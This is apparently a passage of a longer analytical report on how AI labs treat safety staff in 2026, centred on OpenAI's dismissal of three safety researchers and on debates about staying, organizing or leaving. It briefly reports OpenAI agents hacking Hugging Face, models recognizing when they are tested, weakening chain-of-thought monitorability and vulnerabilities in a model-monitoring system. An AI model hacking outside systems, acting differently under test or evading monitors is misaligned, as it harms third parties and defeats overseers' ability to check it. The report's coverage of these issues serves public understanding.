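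Some staff also have more leverage than others. Curi describes "a small cadre" of elite researchers, and the people a lab most needs to keep are often those who make its models more capable. A junior safety researcher who signs the same letter gets some protection from their support, as long as they care about the same cause. Leverage also depends on whether dissatisfied researchers have somewhere better to go. Researchers at OpenAI who wanted a more cautious employer could move to Anthropic, as Leike and Schulman did in 2024. Anthropic's staff have no obvious equivalent option. If they think even Anthropic is reckless, their main alternative is to leave the frontier labs, which deprives Anthropic of their labour but doesn't strengthen a competitor.

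Coxon's leverage was different because it came from publicity rather than scarce skills. Anthropic could presumably replace an employee of four months, but it could not easily answer a former insider who had given up his shares to say that the company was gambling with people's lives. Less celebrated employees can therefore use publicity too, but it generally works only once per person, and Coxon had to give up his access to use it.

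### The complaint from Washington

The researchers' success has annoyed some people whose goodwill OpenAI needs. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy", and that its researchers had "neutered" the company. Other policymakers were frustrated that AI companies alternated between opposing and supporting regulation. Similarly, after Anthropic clashed with senior officials earlier in the year, its own researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

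The complaint suggests a motive for backlash that earlier disputes at the labs mostly lacked. When Leike asked for more computing power, a manager could refuse and carry on. But officials will be less likely to trust a lobbyist who promises OpenAI's support for a bill and then has to withdraw it because the researchers object. Even executives who don't dislike the safety community might reasonably respond by consulting fewer employees about policy or telling them about it later, and they might also prefer to hire people who are less likely to object.

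However, the source was anonymous, and people close to an administration that wants AI companies' support have their own reasons to belittle staff who get in the way. A White House official contradicted the complaint, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and citing an agreement the company had just signed with the president. No OpenAI executive has publicly repeated the complaint. Curi's article appeared on October 2, the day after OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers.

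## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had publicly urged caution during the previous month, and OpenAI's researchers had spent the summer pressing the company to change course. This makes the case the closest yet to a test of the backlash argument. The test is imperfect because Korbak and Balesni also dealt constantly with people outside the company, which gave managers a separate reason to distrust them.

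### Who the three researchers were

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on October 8, describes their careers. Korbak wrote his doctorate on aligning language models with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want. He then worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he co-wrote the company's safety strategy and studied chain-of-thought monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, and monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect signs of a harmful plan by reading those steps. Monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, and Korbak was trying to find out why. He was also METR's technical point of contact when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

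Balesni was a founding member of the testing organization Apollo Research in 2023, and was among the first to notice that models had begun to recognize when they were being tested. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability, and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

Wang joined OpenAI as a policy intern in 2019. She later led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the letter, she coined the term "pacing". The July petition, which 394 OpenAI employees had signed by October, made the term popular.

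Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, confirms that Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation and describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team. This confirmation is useful because people defending themselves in public naturally mention their best work.

Before they took these jobs, the three had worked together on a position paper about monitorability with researchers from across the industry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* dates the paper to July 2025 and summarizes its argument that reading a model's reasoning can help detect risks but is imperfect and may not last as a method. Among them, they had worked for or closely with Anthropic, Apollo, the UK institute and METR. A safety team would value those connections, but a security department would also see each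 one as a way for information to get out.

### From the Astra article to the dismissals

That summer, OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine internal records about the Hugging Face breach, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a separate three-week pilot that ended on August 11, the two organizations tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models. METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI replied that it had patched the ones that affected production, but METR had not checked this.

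On September 1, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, which reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source. During the same two weeks, on September 12, Sam Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators much more access.

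The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed account of the investigation on October 22, and both EconoTimes and Free Press Journal summarize it. According to that report, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and found that some of them had set their messages to him to disappear.

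OpenAI had other reasons to worry about secrecy at the time. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. After such an arrest, a company might well treat any unapproved channel more severely than it would have a few months earlier.

News of the dismissals reached The Wall Street Journal by October 1. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal's first version named nobody, and an update identified the three, citing anonymous sources. Korbak and colleagues say they did not give the story to the media. If that is true, somebody else exposed them to public suspicion before they had said anything.

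### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, by his account, OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. The letter argues that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it, and that close contact with METR was necessary to build trust.

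Balesni describes a similar exit call, in which OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he was discussing the commitments on readable reasoning with board members and top executives, and he checked in with the managers above him and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to raise any specific concerns with the three of them directly.

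Wang's case involves an executive's email inbox, which she had permission to access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not do so. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own with nothing to tell them apart, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She says she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

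If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at about the same time but gave two of them similar reasons and the third an unrelated one. A search for one leak could explain this, since investigators going through three people's messages and user accounts may find a different breach by each person. It could also have happened if managers had already decided to remove all three and then had to find a reason for each.

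The three researchers deny being the source for The Information's article and say they do not know who was. They say they had a motive to prevent the article, because it undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They also deny allegations they had heard about a shared memo to the board, and say OpenAI never raised those allegations with them.

### The letter and OpenAI's answer

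Korbak and his colleagues addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, which share oversight of safety there. They mostly avoided attacking the company and wrote that they were proud to have worked there. They said their main concern was for colleagues who no longer knew which conversations could get them fired.

They made three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow what auditors can see. It should stop developing designs that make models harder to monitor for as long as safety depends on monitoring. It should also publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organizations. By asking for clear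 rules, they supported the researchers' claim that the existing ones were unclear, but also conceded that the company needs some.

On October 7, the day before the letter appeared on X, an unnamed OpenAI research leader circulated an internal memo that the company later gave to reporters. The research leader praised the three researchers' work, "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and denied that OpenAI had retaliated: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Agreeing was a small concession, since Altman had already promised the auditors in public, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had said that he wanted to prevent a race into designs that nobody can monitor.

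OpenAI issued a public statement on October 9. ABC News quotes the company as saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. When TechCrunch asked which policies these were and how OpenAI protects employees who raise safety concerns, the company did not answer directly.

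Employers seldom publish the details of a dismissal, and doing so would have required OpenAI to reveal something about the information it was trying to protect. Its reluctance to share them publicly is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive. If the researchers have described their exit meetings correctly, OpenAI also gave them so little detail in private, which is harder to excuse.

### Misconduct

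OpenAI's explanation may be true. Wang agrees that she opened an executive's email, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they talked to outsiders a great deal. OpenAI's first statement referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which would cover Wang's case as well as the others. The two sides disagree about whether the rules forbade this conduct and whether dismissal was a proportionate response.

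The strongest evidence for OpenAI would be a written policy that predates the conduct, especially one that named approved channels for talking to evaluators. Earlier warnings to the three researchers would also support its case, as would a message in which one of them gave Greenblatt design details he had no right to see. No such evidence is public. The Journal reported that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but did not treat its use as the only reason for the dismissals, and the company's public statement did not mention the app. Disappearing messages look bad, but people also use them for ordinary security, and once deleted they can't serve as evidence for either side.

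It also matters whom OpenAI chose to investigate. Many people at the company presumably knew how Astra worked. If security staff asked a broad group of them to unlock their phones and found that these three had broken the rules, the dismissals look like ordinary enforcement. If security staff asked only the people known for arguing about monitorability, they would have found breaches only among those people, even if other employees commonly did the same things. OpenAI could punish real misconduct in this way and still treat critics worse than other staff. The published accounts name only the three as people whose phones the company asked to see, but a request that led to nothing would not normally become known.

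### Distrust of outside contact

Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of their exit meetings point to a different explanation. Both say managers told them that OpenAI had lost trust in them over their dealings with outside safety organizations. These are the only public descriptions of what managers said in the meetings. They come from one side, nobody has produced a recording, and OpenAI insists that the misconduct went further. Still, the two report hearing nearly the same reason in separate conversations, and it doesn't reflect especially well on either of them.

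This explanation overlaps with the first, because a manager can honestly believe that a researcher who tells an evaluator more than the job requires has broken confidentiality rules. But the two lead to different predictions. If OpenAI objected only to particular disclosures, it would probably have kept working with METR and told staff what they may share. If it had come to see outside safety groups as a threat, it would probably have cut their access or delayed the auditors it had promised.

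Distrust of outsiders does not explain Wang's dismissal well. The reason she gives concerns an internal inbox, and the letter describes no role for her in the dealings with METR. Such distrust would explain her dismissal only if the email was a pretext or if she was among those who wrote to Greenblatt on Signal. The summaries of the Journal's report do not make clear whether she was.

### Reprisal for organizing

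The dismissals support the backlash argument only if they were a response to organized pressure. Some of the timing is consistent with this. All three researchers had posted on X in September in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, and the woman credited with the petition's central idea lost her job about two months after the petition appeared. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

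The dismissals make little sense as a reprisal for the petition, though, because OpenAI itself had endorsed it. Even if all three researchers signed, they would make up less than 1% of the 394 OpenAI signatories. OpenAI did not dismiss Leo Gao or Micah Carroll, whose comments on the petition were at least as blunt as anything the three are known to have posted. None of the three has said that a manager mentioned the petition or their posts.

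Their campaign over monitorability is a more plausible target. Free Press Journal, citing the Journal, reports that they campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. Balesni was taking the same cause to other companies. If he had succeeded, OpenAI might have had to give up designs like the one that reportedly made Astra better, a far bigger concession than endorsing a petition to the government. Any one company would also find it hard to quietly abandon a joint commitment with its rivals.

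Balesni, however, says that board members and executives knew about the work and supported it. If they did, punishing him for it would be strange. But their support may have been weaker than he thought, or it may have come from executives other than those who decided to dismiss him. Messages from before the investigation in which executives complained about the campaign would be strong evidence of reprisal. It would also help to know whether anyone at OpenAI took over the talks with other companies, because managers who only wanted to remove an indiscreet negotiator would have replaced him.

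Based on the public evidence, OpenAI most likely went looking for a leaker, focused on people with many outside contacts, and had little tolerance for what it found. If so, it dismissed the researchers partly to enforce its rules and partly out of distrust, with organizing as a background factor. This is a judgment about which account leaves the least unexplained, and one authentic document could overturn it. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either side's account.

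### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the dismissals became public, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI says it learns by releasing products, finding problems and improving its safeguards. Robinson replied that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow larger as the models become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour people expect of a nuclear plant.

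Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the dismissals. There probably was none, since a magazine essay usually takes more than two days to write and edit. Robinson's published complaint also did not concern punishment. He wrote the reports that accompanied major launches, so he had about as good a view of OpenAI's safety work as anyone, and he concluded that the pace of launches mattered more than any particular rule. His departure therefore supports the second claim, that quiet insiders have little influence to lose, more than the first. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

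### Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

The researchers' most testable fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to push METR out, did not come true. In mid-November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Korbak had dealt with METR, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research. If management had regarded outside safety groups as enemies, it would hardly have invited these two into the company six weeks after the dismissals.

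The agreements are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done if the three had left without protest. Altman had made his promise in September, before the dismissals. By October the letter had drawn the attention of reporters covering the subject to whether he would keep it, so dropping METR would have looked like an admission of guilt.

Anthropic had acted first. On October 15, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI made agreements with more organizations, each with an agreed scope. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and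 ask for a delay. METR's position looks somewhat stronger at Anthropic, though the difference will depend on how narrowly each company interprets its terms.

Neither arrangement fully replaces the sort of contact that Korbak and Balesni had. An assessor with a badge can examine anything within the agreed scope, but has to know what to look for. Staff who work on a model every day know which test gave a strange result and which explanation nobody believed. If they now hesitate to mention these to an outsider, the assessor will get fewer hints about where to look, even with more documents. OpenAI could reduce that problem by publishing the rules the letter asked for, so employees know what they can safely say.

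### Colleagues who stayed

The effect of the dismissals on the people still at OpenAI is hard to know. Forlini describes continuing argument about them inside the company, and the October 7 memo suggests that leaders thought staff needed reassurance. Korbak and his colleagues say that former co-workers had become afraid to speak, and Wang had heard that people inside the company were spreading vague rumours to discredit the three. These accounts presumably came from friends, who are likely to be the most upset. As in most research on silence, nobody has compared these employees with similar people who saw no dismissal.

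Disagreement over safety continued. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

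People at OpenAI were still debating the most sensitive subject in the company less than eight weeks after the dismissals, which counts against the idea that the dismissals silenced staff. But employees who argue freely with one another may still avoid putting their names to a criticism, or stop answering messages from a friend at an outside evaluator. That kind of silence would harm outside scrutiny more than an end to internal debate would, and it would be much harder for a reporter to notice.

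### How the four forms of backlash fare

Distrust is the best supported of the four, at least for the three individuals. OpenAI's own explanation centred on trust, and Korbak and Balesni both report that managers said they had lost it. The backlash argument predicts more broadly that managers come to distrust safety staff as a group. The memo's praise for the researchers' work is some evidence against this, though weak because they had already left. Evidence that safety teams had lost their part in release decisions would be stronger support for the argument, but OpenAI's remark to Axios about new safety requirements suggests that safety work could still delay a launch in November.

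There is no sign of affiliation screening, since OpenAI had hired all three researchers despite their ties to the safety community. But people who have worked at an evaluator keep friends there, and OpenAI's security department, having just read some of those friends' messages, might start to treat that background as a risk. Any such change would show up in hiring over the following year or two, too late to be seen by December 2026.

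More outside organizations now have formal access to restricted information, but informal contact with outsiders has become riskier for staff, because they know that the company may ask to see their personal phones and that two colleagues say they lost their jobs for talking too much. This could be a reasonable trade for a company that fears theft, since contracts are easier to control than personal relationships. It also shifts influence from individual safety researchers, who used to decide when to consult an outside expert, to the managers who negotiate the scope of outside assessments.

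The dismissals certainly happened, but it is much less certain that organizing caused them. OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he shared a document with outside researchers, even though he had not joined a campaign. If the company punishes contact with outsiders rather than organizing, a researcher who talks to outside evaluators every day without signing any petitions may be more likely to be dismissed than a colleague who signs them all.

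## Whether to stay quiet, organize or leave

Safety staff who think their employer is being reckless can keep working quietly, press for change with their colleagues, or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) analyses how customers, employees and citizens respond when an organization gets worse. Some leave, which he called exit, and others try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so more likely to speak up.

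Hirschman's main point was that exit and voice affect each other. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave if ignored. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses its best critics. His example was demanding parents who move their children from a bad state school to a private one, leaving the state school under less pressure to improve. People who worry about AI disagree about whether a lab would decline in the same way if its most worried researchers left, and whether its leaders listen to them now.

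### The case for quiet work

The usual argument for taking a safety job at a lab is more about the work than about influence over executives. An outside researcher who finds a way to make models safer has to hope that somebody at the lab reads about it, likes it and changes how the company trains its models. A researcher inside the company has a manager whose job includes arguing for that change. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, outside ideas may not reach the labs in time.

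But several of the methods labs now use began elsewhere. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if the model is working against its developers, and labs later adopted it. Someone with a good enough idea can therefore change what a lab does without ever having been a loyal employee there.

Another argument for staying is that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger. A commenter made this argument under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post urging staff to quit, despite putting the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%. The commenter wanted worried staff to be in place when many of them could ask their bosses for a pause together, and thought that a strike before then would just get people fired. On this view, staying quiet is a way of preparing to organize, though it is hard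 to know when to start.

### Whether staff should say publicly what they think

In 2025 a safety researcher at Google DeepMind defended quiet influence in an online debate about whether lab employees who would rather everyone stopped building ever more powerful AI should say so publicly. The researcher thought a public statement could damage the company's image and so provoke resistance, while a memo or a comment in a company-wide channel would reach the same colleagues with less risk.

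The researcher thought a company would probably respond to one blunt remark on a podcast by no longer approving that person's interviews, and that only someone who kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions would risk being fired. The researcher worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, which would make it harder to influence the managers who make the important decisions.

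This is the backlash argument, made by someone who was trying to influence such managers. When asked how likely it was, the researcher said it had surely happened to some extent already, because leaders at other labs must have noticed the waves of departures from OpenAI and the apparent coup against Sam Altman. The researcher was inferring what managers think and gave no example of a manager saying it. The researcher also expected a fairly mild reaction, in which leaders would prefer staff not to speak publicly but would not punish them severely.

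Opponents of staying quiet worried more about what the public would conclude from the silence. If alignment researchers can give interviews about their work only if they omit their belief that the race is insane, they argued, listeners will think the experts have things under control. They suggested that researchers mention the belief briefly and in a friendly tone before moving on to the technical subject. If the company objected, a researcher could explain why this was different from an ordinary political opinion. If the company still refused, the researcher could resign and say why.

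The DeepMind researcher replied that large companies are not that consistent. The job of the staff who approve interviews is to protect the company's image, and their caution reveals little about the engineers and executives who decide how to train a model. This is a reasonable defence of quiet work, but it also weakens the backlash argument. If a company's departments are so loosely connected, a petition that angers the communications staff won't necessarily change how engineers treat a safety team.

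A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind changed sides in this debate. While at OpenAI, this person felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when they did not much mind whether they stayed or left. In hindsight, they could often find nothing concrete that had been worth fearing. Employees may therefore overestimate the danger, and fear can keep them quiet even when no one has been punished.

The events of 2026 resolved only part of the question. The DeepMind researcher had doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly call for every company, including their own, to stop. More than 1,000 signed the July petition, but it asked only for the ability to slow down. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks later spoke more bluntly and kept their jobs, but their chief executive was saying similar things.

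### What quiet insiders say they have achieved

Defenders of quiet influence rarely name a decision that it changed. The DeepMind researcher believed that working there did good, through research and by making the company safer in targeted ways, but described these only in general terms. An early OpenAI employee recalled deciding by the first day not to work on anything harmful, including making models more capable. The employee said this was possible because of an easy-going manager, an existing reputation in the field and a company culture that has since changed. This example shows that a valued researcher could choose their own work, but not that they could change what the company did.

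Some shortage of examples would be expected even if quiet influence were common, because employees have to keep internal discussions confidential, leaders usually present good decisions as their own, and dangers that someone quietly removes before launch don't make the news. But the shortage means that anyone deciding whether to protect this influence has to take its value largely on trust.

Unfavourable testimony is easier to find. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an article published on October 5, 2026. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) summarizes their accounts in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Employees described leaders who listened earnestly, promised to change and then did nothing. The eight had known about the dangers before they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they came to trust the companies and the people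 running them less.

All eight had left, so the article was unlikely to include anyone for whom quiet work was going well. Their reasons also varied. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better outside a company. Still, insiders have trouble recognizing a leader who agrees with a complaint and then does nothing, because each meeting feels like progress. They could spend years protecting their influence when leaders only listen to them and don't act.

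According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Jacob Coxon called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake, so his complaint was more limited than many people assumed. In an interview with *Time*, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which colleagues accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own part of it safe. Staff who think this way have stopped trying to change the company's direction. They may still do useful research, but they have little of the influence that management backlash is said to destroy.

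### Holly Elmore's argument that the influence is already gone

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) that safety staff once had influence at the labs and then lost it. In 2016, she thought it made sense to put safety-minded people into OpenAI, since a few of them could shape the culture of a small organization. By the time ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the companies had a method that worked, an extremely valuable product and rivals to beat. From then on, she says, effective altruists on staff could no longer get a company to do something safe that was bad for its business. She regards the fate of OpenAI's safety teams over the next two years as proof.

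Elmore thinks the jobs also do harm outside the companies, because people keep quiet about the danger when they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to get hired, or don't want to quarrel with friends who work at a lab. If so, backlash would have a benefit that its opponents overlook, since people the labs refuse to hire have less reason to be polite about them.

The replies were mostly critical. Owen Cotton-Barratt called her advice overstated and probably harmful. He said working at a lab can give people a better platform to discuss the risks, because they know more and outsiders can see that. He thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less impact if it had come from an unaffiliated group. Another commenter, calebp, thought insiders might steer a company at a critical time, change colleagues' minds or warn governments, but did not claim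 that these benefits necessarily outweigh the drawbacks.

A commenter called Jason suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. He suggested that people who join a lab anyway live well below their salary, keep a circle of friends outside the company, and state publicly in advance what would make them quit. He also asked what would happen if the effective altruists at the labs all left and less cautious people replaced them. Elmore expected almost nothing to change, because she doesn't think the people there now are helping.

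Her account fits the concessions OpenAI made in 2026, most of which followed open complaints by staff. But she overstates her case if she means that quiet staff can achieve nothing, because they can still win safety improvements that require little sacrifice from the company.

### Waiting to sound the alarm

Some insiders accept that they have little influence over daily decisions but want to be present if the company is about to do something catastrophic. A single decision of that kind counts heavily under the break-even rule, so being present for it may be the best reason to avoid provoking managers.

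Critics of the plan say it could fail in several ways. Labs fear leaks and reserve their most sensitive information for senior people, so a junior researcher may never learn of the danger. An insider can probably raise the alarm only once, because managers can move them away from sensitive work even if the law prevents the company from firing them. This gives the insider a reason to wait for better evidence, perhaps until it is too late. The decisive moment may also be hard to recognize, since an expert may see many alarming signs, none of which would convince a politician.

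Organizing reduces some of these problems, because people in different departments together know more than one person does, and politicians are more likely to believe a group. But if early organizing leads managers to restrict information, fewer of those people will know anything worth reporting.

### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

Bengio addressed his letter of October 8, 2026 to the researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on" his work. He admitted that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe his own research was harmless. He asked lab employees to consider whether they were doing the same, but he did not condemn people who stay. He thinks safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

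He also rejects the argument that a responsible company has to stay in the race. Each American lab believes it must get ahead of the others, and all of them cite China, but he thinks neither country, and no company, is prepared to build such systems safely. He doesn't expect governments to regulate them in time either. If he is right, better policies at one lab will not be enough, however much influence its safety staff have.

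Bengio offers people who leave AI companies another place to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he writes that LawZero and similar organizations lack time and people. He is therefore recruiting as well as warning, though he began warning about AI before he founded LawZero.

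Whether people leave may depend as much on having somewhere to go as on the argument for leaving. Waging Nonviolence (2026) links people's decisions to stop serving repressive governments to practical concerns such as money, protection from retribution and whether the opposition will respect or blame them. People without an alternative community to join are less likely to defect. For AI researchers, that community has grown. 不懂经 mentions AVERI, an independent auditing organization founded by former lab employees, and Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR.

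Benton gives a different reason for leaving than Bengio does. He thinks governments will lack the political will to restrain AI companies as long as outsiders can't see what the companies are building, and he wants to prove that independent checks are possible. Anthropic now gives METR staff employee-like access, so someone who leaves a lab for an evaluator may lose less access to information than before and gain more freedom to publish.

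No researcher who stayed seems to have published a direct answer to Bengio's letter. Hubinger came closest a month earlier, when he agreed with Coxon about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Joe Carlsmith had given a similar reason for joining the company. Both rely on the idea that one lab is better than the others and that their presence helps keep it that way. Bengio could accept this and still object, because a somewhat better lab can increase the pressure on its rivals to move faster.

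### Organizing, or refusing the work

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that outsiders pay too much attention to chief executives and too little to the people who build the models. An accomplished AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but the essay still calls lab staff possibly the most powerful workforce in modern history and says executives privately agree.

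The essay proposes that staff use this power to gain a permanent role in decisions. They could elect a representative to the company's board, set up works councils (formal bodies through which employees advise managers), or agree on common approaches with staff at other labs. These ideas resemble the demands of the DeepMind union organizers a year later. Such arrangements would make influence depend less on whether managers like the person giving the advice.

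Brookings also says that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that leaders control training budgets that can reach billions of dollars. It adds that when people resign because they can't change the company, others take their place, "often with similar ideas". This contradicts the commenter who expects replacements to care far less. If Brookings is right, resigning does less harm to a lab's safety work than that commenter fears, but it also puts less pressure on the lab's managers.

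Another proposal, which circulated online after Coxon resigned, was to stay at the company, refuse to do harmful work, and wait to be fired. Its supporters argued that dismissing a respected researcher for acting on conscience would look much worse than accepting a resignation. They also argued that managers would want to negotiate, that colleagues would see that refusal was possible, and that the refuser would hold a job that might otherwise go to someone with fewer scruples.

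Critics replied that a rich company doesn't have to fire anyone. It can give the refuser a harmless job with no influence and wait for a mistake that makes firing them look reasonable, whereas someone who resigns chooses when to leave and how to explain it. OpenAI's dismissals three weeks later illustrate the risk, although the three researchers had not refused any work. Because the company accused them of misconduct, the public argument was more about phones, emails and confidentiality than about the safety concerns they wanted to discuss.

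Refusal also suits some employees better than others. If a capabilities researcher declines to help train the next model, everyone will understand the protest. Most safety staff are assigned work meant to make models safer, so if they stop working in protest at the company's general direction, managers can truthfully say that they are not doing their jobs. Refusing one specific task, such as approving a report they consider misleading, would be easier to defend. Outsiders can also confirm a resignation much more easily than a refusal inside a company.

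### What happens when insiders turn against a government

Some people in this debate have looked for evidence in politics. *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025) examines periods in which democracies became less democratic. Governments depend on institutions that political scientists call pillars of support. As Just Security explains, security forces carry out orders, bureaucrats administer policies and businesses contribute money. A government may have to change course if enough of them withdraw their help.

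Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling collected data on resistance campaigns and four of these pillars in a random sample of backsliding periods. They recorded how campaigners tried to win over the people in each pillar, and what those people did after changing sides. They found that quiet diplomacy and relationship-building were the most effective ways to win people over. Once people had changed sides, noncooperation, such as refusing a task or stopping work, was particularly successful.

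Discussions of AI labs quote figures from research on campaigns for democracy. When a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach, the pillar it targeted (an institution or group that the regime depended on) moved towards democracy about 39% of the time. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign at all. Once insiders had changed sides, noncooperation succeeded 67% of the time and verbal protest 33%.

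The 39% figure describes outsiders who quietly persuade people inside an institution, so it doesn't show that safety staff should stay quiet. The closest equivalent at a lab is someone from METR or Redwood Research who builds relationships with employees, or perhaps an employee who wins over colleagues one at a time. The figure doesn't measure how often a quiet employee changes the chief executive's mind. The 67% and 33% figures do describe insiders, and they favour those who refuse to cooperate over those who only speak. Together, the findings favour patient private organizing followed by open refusal, though managers would probably object to this more than to a petition.

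The numbers are also less certain than they look. The data cover 293 tactics by people inside the pillars, and 57% of these were verbal or physical protest. The remaining 126 or so include noncooperation and a small number of changes of loyalty. If the 67% came from 6 successes in 9 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. If it came from 40 successes in 60, the range would still be about 53% to 78%. Anyone can check how Pinckney and Trilling classified each case in their *Codebook and Replication Data*.

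Even with a much larger sample, the comparison would not show what caused the successes. Civil servants may refuse orders mainly when a government already looks weak, which would make their refusal appear more effective than it was. Campaigners may also turn to pressure when an institution has already ignored politer approaches, which could explain why pressure seemed less effective than doing nothing.

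The study concerns elected governments, and many of the people who broke with them risked their careers and friendships rather than their lives, much as lab employees do. This weakens the objection that the analogy fails because opponents of authoritarian governments face violence and labs don't use any. A more important difference is that if a lab's employees stopped cooperating, its competitors would carry on, whereas no rival government is ready to take over the work of a country's civil servants. But a lab is more vulnerable than a government to losing a few hundred employees, because without the right researchers it might not be able to train its next model.

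### How one person's choice affects the others

Coxon's resignation prompted colleagues to speak more openly. Only Hubinger and Marks spoke as employees, since Benton, by his own account, had already left Anthropic in late August. Still, having two senior employees speak out made the warning harder to dismiss as one man's opinion.

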